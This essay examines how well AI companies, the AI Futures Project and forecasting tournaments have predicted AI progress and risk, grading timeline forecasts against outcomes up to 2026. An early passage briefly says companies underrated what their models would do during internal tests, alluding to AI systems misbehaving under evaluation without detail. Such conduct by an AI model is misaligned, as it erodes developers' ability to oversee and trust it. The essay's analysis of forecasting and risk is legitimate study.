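The case that AI companies exaggerate danger rests mainly on GPT-2 and a warning about biology. OpenAI withheld GPT-2, which turned out to be nearly harmless. Four years later, Amodei warned of a biological danger that might arrive in two to three years. Two years after his warning, AI gave beginners no clear advantage in a real laboratory. People who believe that AI will soon transform everything may be too quick to infer a model's effects on the world from its knowledge, because those effects also depend on materials, skill and motive.

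The case that they underestimate danger rests on the break-ins and on how quickly some of the feared abilities arrived. Amodei had emphasized biology, but he also told the Senate that he was concerned about large-scale misuse of AI in cybersecurity, and that part of his warning has held up much better. Between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic found individual criminals and a lone activist running campaigns against many victims, which a year earlier would have required many skilled operators. The damage came first in cybersecurity because an attacker can do most of the work there on a computer.

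Both cases are partly right because they concern different kinds of forecast. The companies worried too early about outsiders misusing their models, at least for GPT-2 and possibly for biology, and worried too little about what the models would do during the companies' own tests. Google's employees were likewise more optimistic about meeting their own deadlines than about outside events. A company's assurance that its own systems are under control therefore deserves more skepticism than its warnings about misuse, though this conclusion rests on only a handful of cases.

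Belief in AGI may not be the cause of either error. The virologists and superforecasters who overestimated how much AI would help with laboratory work mostly had no reason to promote an AI company. Organizations of every kind also overlook faults in their own operations, as NASA's managers did before *Challenger*.

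## The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, gives probabilities with its forecasts and explains why it changes them, which AI companies rarely do. Daniel Kokotajlo founded it after leaving OpenAI in 2024, and its work is based on the expectation that AGI could arrive within a few years. Its members don't sell AI, so they gain less money from predicting early dates than company staff do, though these predictions do bring the group attention.

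### "What 2026 Looks Like"

In August 2021, fifteen months before ChatGPT was released, Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", an essay that imagined AI progress year by year. The table compares some of its main claims with what happened.

| Year | Claim | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | Large models trained on images as well as text make GPT-3 obsolete | Roughly right; OpenAI trained GPT-4 that year but released it in 2023 |
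| 2023 | Revenue can repay training costs within about a year | Right, as far as outsiders can tell |
| 2024 | The largest training run uses about 5 × 10²⁵ operations | About right |
| 2024 | The US and China fight over chips, with export controls | Right; US controls began in 2022 |
| 2024 | Hype fades because chatbots have already won most of their users | Wrong |
| 2025 | AI plays the board game Diplomacy as well as human experts | Too late; Meta's Cicero came close in 2022 |
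| 2026 | AI assistants that act on their own become common | Right |

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) scored all 35 of the original essay's claims about 2022 to 2024. Its yearly figures add up to 19 correct, nine partly correct or ambiguous, and seven wrong. Accuracy fell for later years, from seven of nine claims correct for 2022 to seven of 16 for 2024. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* that a reader who missed the essay's date could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history".

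That is impressive for 2021, but the essay gave no probabilities, and people remember it partly because it turned out well. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year later, and nobody went back to count the failed scenarios by other writers. Two of his clearest errors came from being too cautious. He thought chatbots would be running out of new users by 2024, and AI nearly mastered Diplomacy about three years before he expected it to master the game. OpenAI's staff also guessed too low about ChatGPT.

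### Grading "AI 2027"

The next scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), describes a fictional company that automates its coding early in 2027 and builds superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, by the end of that year. Kokotajlo has said that these developments were harder to predict than anything in his first essay, which mostly extended ordinary trends.

In *Comments on "AI 2027"*, Randaly (2025) called the forecast's title "very odd" because the forecasters' median dates for a superhuman coder were 2028, 2030 and 2033. The AI Futures Project replied that 2027 was its most likely single year, not its median. According to the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), several newspapers later compared 2027 with its newer medians, which made the delay look larger than it was.

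In February 2026, the group estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of its scenario's pace (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). Eli Lifland, a superforecaster, co-wrote the scenario.

The 65% averages very different results. The scenario predicted that AI's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, against a predicted $18 billion, and its valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of June. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a typical run of the group's model, but at 0.66 times the pace shown in the graph it had published, which contained an error.

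The result also depends on the method of averaging. The AI Futures Project averaged by category. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%, but seven of the 15 concerned computing power. The group also marked itself down for AI's contribution to research, mainly because it had since decided that this contribution was smaller at the start of 2025 than it had thought. It said in a comment that this was "arguably" too harsh. By August 2026 the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%.

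A single figure for the pace of progress can't capture events that went in a different direction from the scenario. In the scenario, the leading company was three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the group estimated the real lead at zero to two months. The scenario also imagined that China would consolidate its AI projects by mid-2026, which the group conceded had not happened.

Political predictions are easier to grade generously. In the scenario, "AI safety sympathizers" lose their positions inside the leading lab in 2027. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had contributed estimates to the scenario, saw the same political logic in President Trump's order that federal agencies stop using Claude. The order resembles the prediction, but it targeted an AI company's product rather than safety sympathizers inside a lab.

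### How the dates moved

The group uses three milestones. An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher is AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. By AGI the group means AI that matches or beats the best human specialists at nearly every kind of mental work. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster in the table, first published a date in August 2026.

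| Update | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead | Evidence given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Around January 2025 | AGI | 2027 | 2032 | – | Lifland: higher scores than expected on a test of AI research |
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 | – | Kokotajlo: the gap between benchmarks and real work; Lifland: the group's first model |
| July and August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 | – | Kokotajlo: a talk with Greenblatt about progress in 2025; Lifland: errors in the model, and METR's first trial |
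| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 | – | Slower progress than in the scenario; early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 | – | The finished model |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – | The same |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – | Faster growth in time horizons; Claude Opus 4.6; sales of coding agents |
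| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 | Estimates of coding speed-up and revenue |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

The medians don't show how unsure the forecasters were. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's 80% range for an automated coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, while Lifland's much wider range ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

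Outside criticism was part of the reason the group's timelines lengthened in 2025. That June, a physicist published a long critique of its first model. In one version of the model, each doubling of AI's time horizon took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, the whole infinite series of doublings takes 50 months (5/0.1). The time horizon then becomes infinite by a fixed date almost regardless of where it starts, so the forecast depends mostly on the choice of curve.

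After a critique of their timeline model, the AI 2027 forecasters agreed that a graph they had shared did not represent the model's typical output. They dropped one of their arguments and later built a new model. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Mowshowitz said the objections were excellent but complained that the critic was holding the forecast to the standards of physics. In July, Lifland changed his median to a date two years later, partly because of the corrections.

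### Extrapolating the coding speed-up

The mid-2026 update introduced a simpler model. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, assumed that the gain from AI, meaning the coding speed-up minus 1, doubles at a steady rate. The model needs only three numbers: today's speed-up *u*, the doubling time *d*, and the speed-up *U* at which an automated coder exists. The wait is:

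t = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current speed-up of 2x, a doubling time of five months and a speed-up of 20x when the automated coder arrives. The gain, which is the speed-up minus 1, therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. In the table, only the current speed-up varies.

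| Speed-up in August 2026 | Source of the figure | Automated coder arrives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.04x | METR's second experiment, new participants | April 2030 |
| 1.2x | METR's second experiment, returning participants | May 2029 |
| 1.7x | Greenblatt's private estimate for AI research work | August 2028 |
| 2x | Kokotajlo's median | May 2028 |
| 4x | Anthropic's staff survey in April | September 2027 |

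The published estimates of the current speed-up thus spread the date over more than two and a half years. Halving the gain (the speed-up minus 1) always adds five months, so an error of a given size shifts the date more when the speed-up is near 1 than when it is large. The date also depends heavily on the doubling time. Starting from 2x, a doubling time of three and a half months gives November 2027, and one of eight months gives June 2029. Raising the final speed-up from 20x to 32x adds less than four months.

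Kokotajlo estimated the doubling time partly from surveys of Anthropic's staff. By the group's reading, the speed-up that staff reported rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. He accepted that staff probably exaggerate, but argued that this doesn't affect the doubling time unless the exaggeration is growing. That is true if they inflate the gain, meaning the speed-up minus one, by a constant proportion. The reported gain rose from 0.25 to 3, or about three and a half doublings. But if staff inflate their total speed instead, say by a factor of 1.2, the true gain rose from about 0.04 to 2.3, which is nearly six doublings from a much lower start. The surveys can't show which way staff exaggerate.

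The group also extrapolated time horizons and company revenue, and the three methods gave similar dates. This agreement made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same people chose the inputs to all three methods. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, and acknowledged that they might still have leaned toward their existing views without noticing.

### The November shortening

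METR published its report on Anthropic on November 5, 2026. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that every author now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave AGI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at only 50%. Lifland's median for an automated coder, an easier milestone, had been January 2030, so his expectations moved at least two years earlier in twelve weeks.

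The group inferred from METR's figures that progress at Anthropic was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. With Kokotajlo's aggressive settings, its August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The group then estimated new dates in several ways. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's chart of how much research work AI had automated gave late 2027. Self-reported speed-ups gave the latest date, mid-2028.

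The earliest date, February 2027, came from the full model after the authors had discarded every simulated future that didn't match the 1.7x figure. This is the least convincing of the methods. When a model assigns a probability of less than 4% to what happened, the most likely explanation is that something in the model is wrong, and the few runs that fit may be wrong in the same way. The authors looked for the error but reached no firm conclusion. METR's estimate, which came with a wide range, might also be too high.

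Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer largely supporting METR's findings, but later had doubts. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) suggested that Anthropic had probably given its researchers more computing power for experiments as they became more productive. By Greenblatt's formula, doubling that computing power makes progress 1.24 times as fast without extra help from AI.

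Tadepalli also distrusted Slack polls in which Anthropic's staff had reported working up to 12 times as fast. Even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that the company should rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. OpenAI had asked its researchers what share of headcount they would give up to avoid going back from its newest models to GPT-5.2. The median answer was 40%, which implies a speed-up of only about 1.3x, but that figure leaves out what people had already gained from earlier models.

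These objections weaken the claim that AI caused the acceleration more than they weaken the new dates. The authors had already warned that self-reports might be too high, and the method that relied on them most directly gave the latest date. Extending the recent pace without further acceleration still produced a forecast of a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027. Extra computing does affect the dates, however, if Anthropic can't keep adding it at the same rate.

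AGI before 2028 has less support. Tadepalli pointed out that METR had studied only AI research, and that other fields may need data that AI can't collect quickly. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thought METR's report was strong evidence that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow it.

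### Openness or overreaction?

Long runs of revisions in the same direction are a warning sign of poor calibration. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved earlier four times between 2018 and 2022, from roughly 2070 to 2027. It then stayed the same for two years before moving later four times by January 2026, and his dates have since moved earlier three times. Of the ten revisions after his first, eight went in the same direction as the one before. For Lifland, whose date went from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, the count was seven of nine.

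If each direction were a coin flip, runs at least this long would occur about 5% of the time for Kokotajlo and 9% for Lifland. This is only a hint that they update too slowly on news, because the two men influence each other and changes in their dates need not be random like coin flips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, suspected the same of the November changes. He thought the new dates had moved in the right direction, but that many people were "fixing their failure to update previously", since the companies had been describing their faster progress for months.

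The round trip since 2025 points to the opposite fault, overreacting to new evidence. If Kokotajlo gave AGI by the end of 2027 a 50% chance in January 2025, 20% a year later and 50% again now, his squared changes would add up to 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18, and he would be exactly as uncertain as when he began. The final move to 0% or 100%, when the answer is known, would add 0.5² = 0.25, for a total of 0.43. Augenblick and Rabin showed that a rational forecaster who starts at 50% averages 0.25 over the whole life of the question. One such trip can easily be bad luck, but a habit of making them would mean that he overreacts.

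The reasons for each revision are more informative than the pattern. The August 2025 revision, which moved the dates later, was well argued. Kokotajlo largely endorsed the views in Greenblatt (2025), *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. Greenblatt found that time horizons were doubling every 135 days, compared with every 185 days in 2024, but had thought much faster progress was a real possibility for 2025. When that progress didn't come, later dates were the correct response.

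The AI Futures Project shortened its timelines in April 2026 partly because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo. According to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he had believed that an automated coder would need an 80% time horizon of three years, but cut this to one year because of the model. With horizons doubling every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months, roughly a third of the total shift. The group also gave some weight to company researchers' repeated predictions of early automation.

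Lifland has been unusually frank about how the people around him influence his forecasts. In 2021 he discounted short timelines because he thought people in AI safety were selected for believing in them. In 2024 his median moved from 2038 to 2035, and he thinks this was partly because he was spending time with such people. His dates and Kokotajlo's were about 30 years apart in 2021 and three years apart by April 2025. Shared evidence explains much of that convergence but, by Lifland's own account, not all of it.

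The AI Futures Project spent 2025 moving its dates away from 2027, the year in its most famous title. This record fits openness to evidence better than stubbornness, though it also fits a tendency to give the latest evidence too much weight. The November revision is the most likely example of this tendency, because its largest single source was one report about one company.

Mowshowitz worried that some people were overreacting, but still put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 only a little below 50%. If the group's "likely" means 60% and Mowshowitz's figure is 45%, the outcome will favor one forecast over the other by less than 1.4 to 1. The group's forecast also assumes that companies and governments don't slow AI down, so if they do so first, nobody will be able to score it.

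## Tournaments in which believers and doubters answered the same questions

Company staff and outsiders have mostly forecast different things, at different times and under different definitions. Tournaments avoid this problem because everyone answers the same questions and is scored by the same rule. Few AI company employees have entered so far, however, so tournaments can test whether people who expect AGI soon forecast better or worse than others, but not how working at an AI company affects their forecasting.

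### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to forecast threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were superforecasters and the rest were experts in these subjects. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and the institute scored the forecasts on those questions in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

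AI advanced faster than either group expected. The table gives the probabilities both groups assigned to four results, as listed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
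| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we read each figure as the chance of progress at least that fast, a calibrated group should average about 50%, because progress should be faster than its median forecast half the time. With four independent results, a calibrated group would average 9.7% or less about one time in a thousand, and 24.6% or less about one time in 25. Both groups underestimated the speed of progress, the superforecasters by much more.

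But the four results were not independent, since better language models improved all of them. On Olympiad gold alone, the experts gave the outcome 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the ratios for all four results, which assumes independence, gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favor. If all four reflect a single surprise, the evidence is closer to that from one typical question, or about 3 to 1.

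The experts' belief in near-term AGI was also weak by the standards of an AI company. On another question, they gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while the superforecasters gave 1%.

Experts were also more optimistic than superforecasters about climate technology, but there their forecasts were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tons that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts expected more progress in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate only where progress was fast. Their better record on AI may therefore be partly due to a general optimism about the technologies they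 know best.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat a rule that predicted no change, or one that extended the current trend. Many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, so cautious forecasts tended to score well. A no-change rule would have missed Olympiad gold and still done well overall. That believers and doubters were equally accurate on average on such questions is therefore weak evidence about who would foresee a large change like AGI.

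The institute had hoped to use people's accuracy on short-run questions to judge whose views on long-term danger to trust. It found correlations close to zero between that accuracy and participants' estimates of existential risk, meaning the risk of a catastrophe as bad as human extinction. People who feared AI most forecast about as accurately as people who hardly feared it.

A modest link could still have gone unnoticed. With 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant, and a score based on 38 questions, many of them related, is a noisy measure of skill. Fear of AI also differs from expecting AGI soon, since someone can expect AGI soon and think it will be safe.

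### The Olympiad disagreement

In late 2021, Paul Christiano, who had left OpenAI earlier that year, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, publicly debated how suddenly AI would become powerful. Both took the danger from advanced AI very seriously, but Christiano expected fairly smooth progress, with each advance building visibly on the last, while Yudkowsky thought large jumps were more likely. They looked for a question that they would answer differently and that would be settled within a few years, and chose whether an AI could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%.

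Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold level in July 2025, at the last contest before the deadline. That result favors Yudkowsky's forecast over Christiano's by at least 2 to 1. If no AI had won gold, the result would have favored Christiano's forecast by only about 1.1 to 1, because both men thought failure was likely.

Christiano was partly right to be cautious. He had put the chance that an AI would solve the contest's hardest problem below 4%, and neither company's model solved the sixth problem, which was the hardest in 2025.

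The result doesn't show that people with earlier dates for AGI forecast better. Yudkowsky and Christiano were arguing about how smooth progress would be, and Yudkowsky gave a minimum probability after little study of the question. Christiano was the doubter of the two, but he gave Olympiad gold over three times the probability that superforecasters gave it the following year. Someone who is skeptical compared with other people who worry about AI can still expect faster progress than almost anyone else does.

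### The AI Digest survey

AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, ran a much larger contest at the start of 2025. It invited people through its newsletter and posts on X to forecast results for the end of the year, and 421 took part. Epoch AI analyzed the answers with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

These entrants were mostly believers. Half expected machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and 90% expected them by 2040. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, like human extinction. Nearly three-quarters said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, but most of them had five years or less. The analysis doesn't give the number who worked at leading AI companies, and a contest open to newsletter readers probably drew few of them.

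Entrants could add a range that they were 80% sure contained the answer. The last column gives the share of valid ranges that did.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Ranges containing the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software bugs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
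| Cybench, professional cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% | 73.0% |

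Some people answered before OpenAI announced o3, which raised three of the starting scores to those in the table. Before the announcement, the median FrontierMath forecast was about 30% below the eventual result, and afterward it was about 10% above.

The benchmark forecasts were good, with misses in both directions. The worst forecast was for Cybench, where entrants expected a gain of 27 points and AI gained 47. On SWE-bench Verified, they expected a gain of 16 points and AI gained nine. That seven-point miss is small relative to a score of 81%, but progress was only a little over half what they had forecast. *AI 2027* was also too optimistic about this benchmark.

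Revenue surprised the entrants most. The starting figure was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue as of August 2024. At the end of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualized revenue of about $6.4 billion. Many entrants expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the corrected figure gives only $19.2 billion, which was too low. The companies' own revenue plans were mostly too low as well.

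Entrants made the opposite error about public opinion, expecting the share of Americans most worried about technology to rise about fivefold when it rose by about half. Some of those with the highest forecasts thought job losses and fears about safety would alarm the public. They seem to have assumed that other people would soon see AI as they did, an easy mistake for believers to make, though Epoch AI suspects many just chose a round number.

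The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of its own models' dangers. The median forecasts were 65% for autonomy, 60% for cybersecurity and 30% for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three, which gives those forecasts a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. Forecasts for a fourth category, persuasion, can't be scored because OpenAI removed it.

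Epoch AI thinks the 30% was too low because forecasters underestimated how much AI could help beginners make weapons. But in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, beginners with mid-2025 models did no better than those without them. OpenAI could raise its rating as a precaution, so the forecasters may have judged the danger reasonably but misjudged when OpenAI would raise it.

### How good were the ranges?

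Across all seven questions, 702 of 906 ranges (77%) contained the result, close to the 80% that entrants claimed. The share was 81% for the five benchmarks and 65% for revenue and public concern. When Ben-David and colleagues studied financial executives, only 36% of the executives' 80% ranges contained the result. People who expect AI to transform the world within fifteen years can evidently give sensible margins of error for a benchmark one year ahead.

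These percentages rest on much less evidence than 906 ranges suggest, because the survey produced only seven results, and five of them were test scores that tend to rise together. Each question had a single result, so most people's ranges for it were right or wrong together. If FrontierMath had ended the year at 75%, which Epoch AI's analyst had considered a reasonable forecast, far fewer of the same ranges would probably have contained the result.

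Only about a third of the people who answered each question gave a valid range, and they may have been more careful than the others. Entry was also voluntary. People who expected to do badly, or who had views on AI but didn't care about numbers, had little reason to enter, so the results describe believers who like having their forecasts scored.

### Comparing earlier and later dates

The most direct test of belief in near-term AGI is in a footnote to Epoch AI's analysis. It compares the scores of entrants who expected human-level machines by 2030 with the scores of those who expected them later, across the five benchmarks. Higher scores are better, and the leaderboard ran from about −6 to 2.

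| Expected date of human-level machines | Mean score | Median score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 or earlier | −0.014 | 0.023 |
| After 2030 | 0.059 | 0.088 |

People with later dates did slightly better, but the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.39). Based on a range calculated from the p-value, the later group could plausibly be ahead by up to about 0.24 points or behind by up to about 0.09. Either gap would be small compared with the spread between individuals.

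Entrants who expected AGI sooner tended to predict higher benchmark scores. Their forecasts were no less accurate overall because results often fell between the two groups' predictions. For example, if one group had predicted 45% on FrontierMath and the other 36%, a result near 41% would have left them about equally wrong.

The comparison covers a narrow range of views, however. About four-fifths of the "later" group still expected human-level machines by 2040. Epoch AI was comparing people who expected the world to change completely within about five years with people who mostly expected that to take up to fifteen. Real doubters, who expect human-level AI after 2060 or never, might have done better or worse than both groups.

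Believers and doubters also may not disagree about benchmark scores. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away. Much of their disagreement is about what high benchmark scores mean for real work. Two such people could make the same forecasts for all five tests, and so be rated equally accurate, even if one expected AGI 20 years before the other. The footnote gives no such split for revenue, public concern or OpenAI's ratings, where a difference in worldview might have mattered more.

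So belief in very early AGI did not noticeably worsen these people's forecasts of test scores one year ahead, even though the research on committed groups gave reasons to expect it would. But this is little evidence of how accurate their AGI dates are, since those are longer forecasts of something much harder to measure.

### Fast years and slow years

Both contests covered a period in which AI improved quickly, which favors forecasters who expect rapid progress. Older forecasts show how much the timing and choice of questions can affect the results.

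In 2019, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy paid for a set of AI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, with prizes for accuracy. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023), Prieto scored the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. The forecasts as a whole were not biased toward faster or slower progress, but the crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers. A forecaster who expected faster progress than the crowd did would have gained on the benchmark questions and lost on the others, so the winner depended partly on how many of each the organizers included. Prieto doubted that all the questions were good measures of AI progress, since some concerned supercomputers that people mostly use for other work.

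AI researchers' forecasting errors changed even more from one survey to the next. Asterisk graded Grace's 2016 survey in 2023 and found that the respondents had done well, placing as many of the 12 scorable milestones too early as too late. It also found that all nine milestones AI had reached came sooner than respondents to the 2022 survey expected, and that those respondents had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of coming so early.

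The nine-to-nothing result is weaker evidence of miscalibration than it looks, because every median date in the 2022 survey was 2024 or later. By 2023, a milestone could have arrived early but could not yet be late. Three of the nine had also already happened when the researchers answered, which may have confused them. The eight very early arrivals are better evidence, because if the researchers were calibrated, only about three of the survey's 32 milestones should have arrived that early.

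A forecaster who always expects fast progress might thus have looked too bold on many questions before 2022 and perceptive on benchmarks afterward, without learning anything. To distinguish skill from habit, organizers need the same people's scores from years when AI progresses at different speeds. AI Digest has run its survey again for 2026, but progress has been fast that year too.

### The expert panel in 2026

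The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts and superforecasters has kept underestimating AI. Between November 20 and December 20, 2025, its members forecast the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI*. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the median expert's forecast for 2030.

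But that set held only 15 hard problems, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the institute's post. The median forecast was equivalent to solving about two of them, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. The forecast was still much too low, but it missed by only about three problems.

The panel was too cautious in the same way about time horizons. In May, Anthropic's Mythos model almost reached the level the panel had forecast for the end of 2026. The panel's answers also suggest that superforecasters are no longer the doubters. In 2022, they assigned less than half the probability that experts did to advances AI later made. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that by the spring of 2026, superforecasters' median date for an AI that completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability was 2028, compared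 with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

Individual doubters have also changed their minds. In August, the forecaster de Neufville withdrew a year-old judgement that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). At the time, AI agents held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus contest. People who keep score of their own forecasts seem to give up a doubt fairly quickly when the results go against it. It is harder to say whether believers would do the same during a period of slow AI progress, because there hasn't been one recently.

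### Forecasts by employer

At launch, 76 of the same panel's 339 experts worked in industry, including 20 at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The other groups were computer scientists, economists and policy researchers.

Murphy and colleagues compared each pair of groups on every question where a higher or lower answer clearly meant faster AI progress. Only 32 of 408 comparisons were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 20. Differences between individual experts accounted for about half of the variation in forecasts, but the experts' line of work explained very little of it. Murphy and colleagues wrote that these results raise questions about the popular idea that AI company employees expect faster progress than others.

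That goes further than the data support, because three-quarters of the industry group didn't work at leading companies. If the 20 who did gave some event a 75% chance on average, and the other 56 gave it 50%, the industry average would be 57%. If outsiders also said 50%, the gap would be only seven points, which a comparison between small groups could easily miss. So the panel's results are compatible with the large gap that Sacher and colleagues found between Anthropic's staff and the public.

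These comparisons also show what people expect, not how accurate they were. The institute said in 2025 that it would compare the accuracy of different kinds of experts as questions resolved, but no scores by employer appear to be public. Even if it released them, 20 people would be too few for a precise answer. Their average accuracy would have to differ from that of the other 319 experts by about two-thirds of a standard deviation for the comparison to detect the difference reliably, and by more if some of the 20 skipped questions. The gap in accuracy between groups in the 2022 tournament was less than a third of that size.

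A larger sample would be easy to collect, since Anthropic has already polled more than a thousand of its employees. If a company asked its staff to answer the panel's questions with probabilities, and scored the answers anonymously, it could grade the benchmark forecasts within a year.
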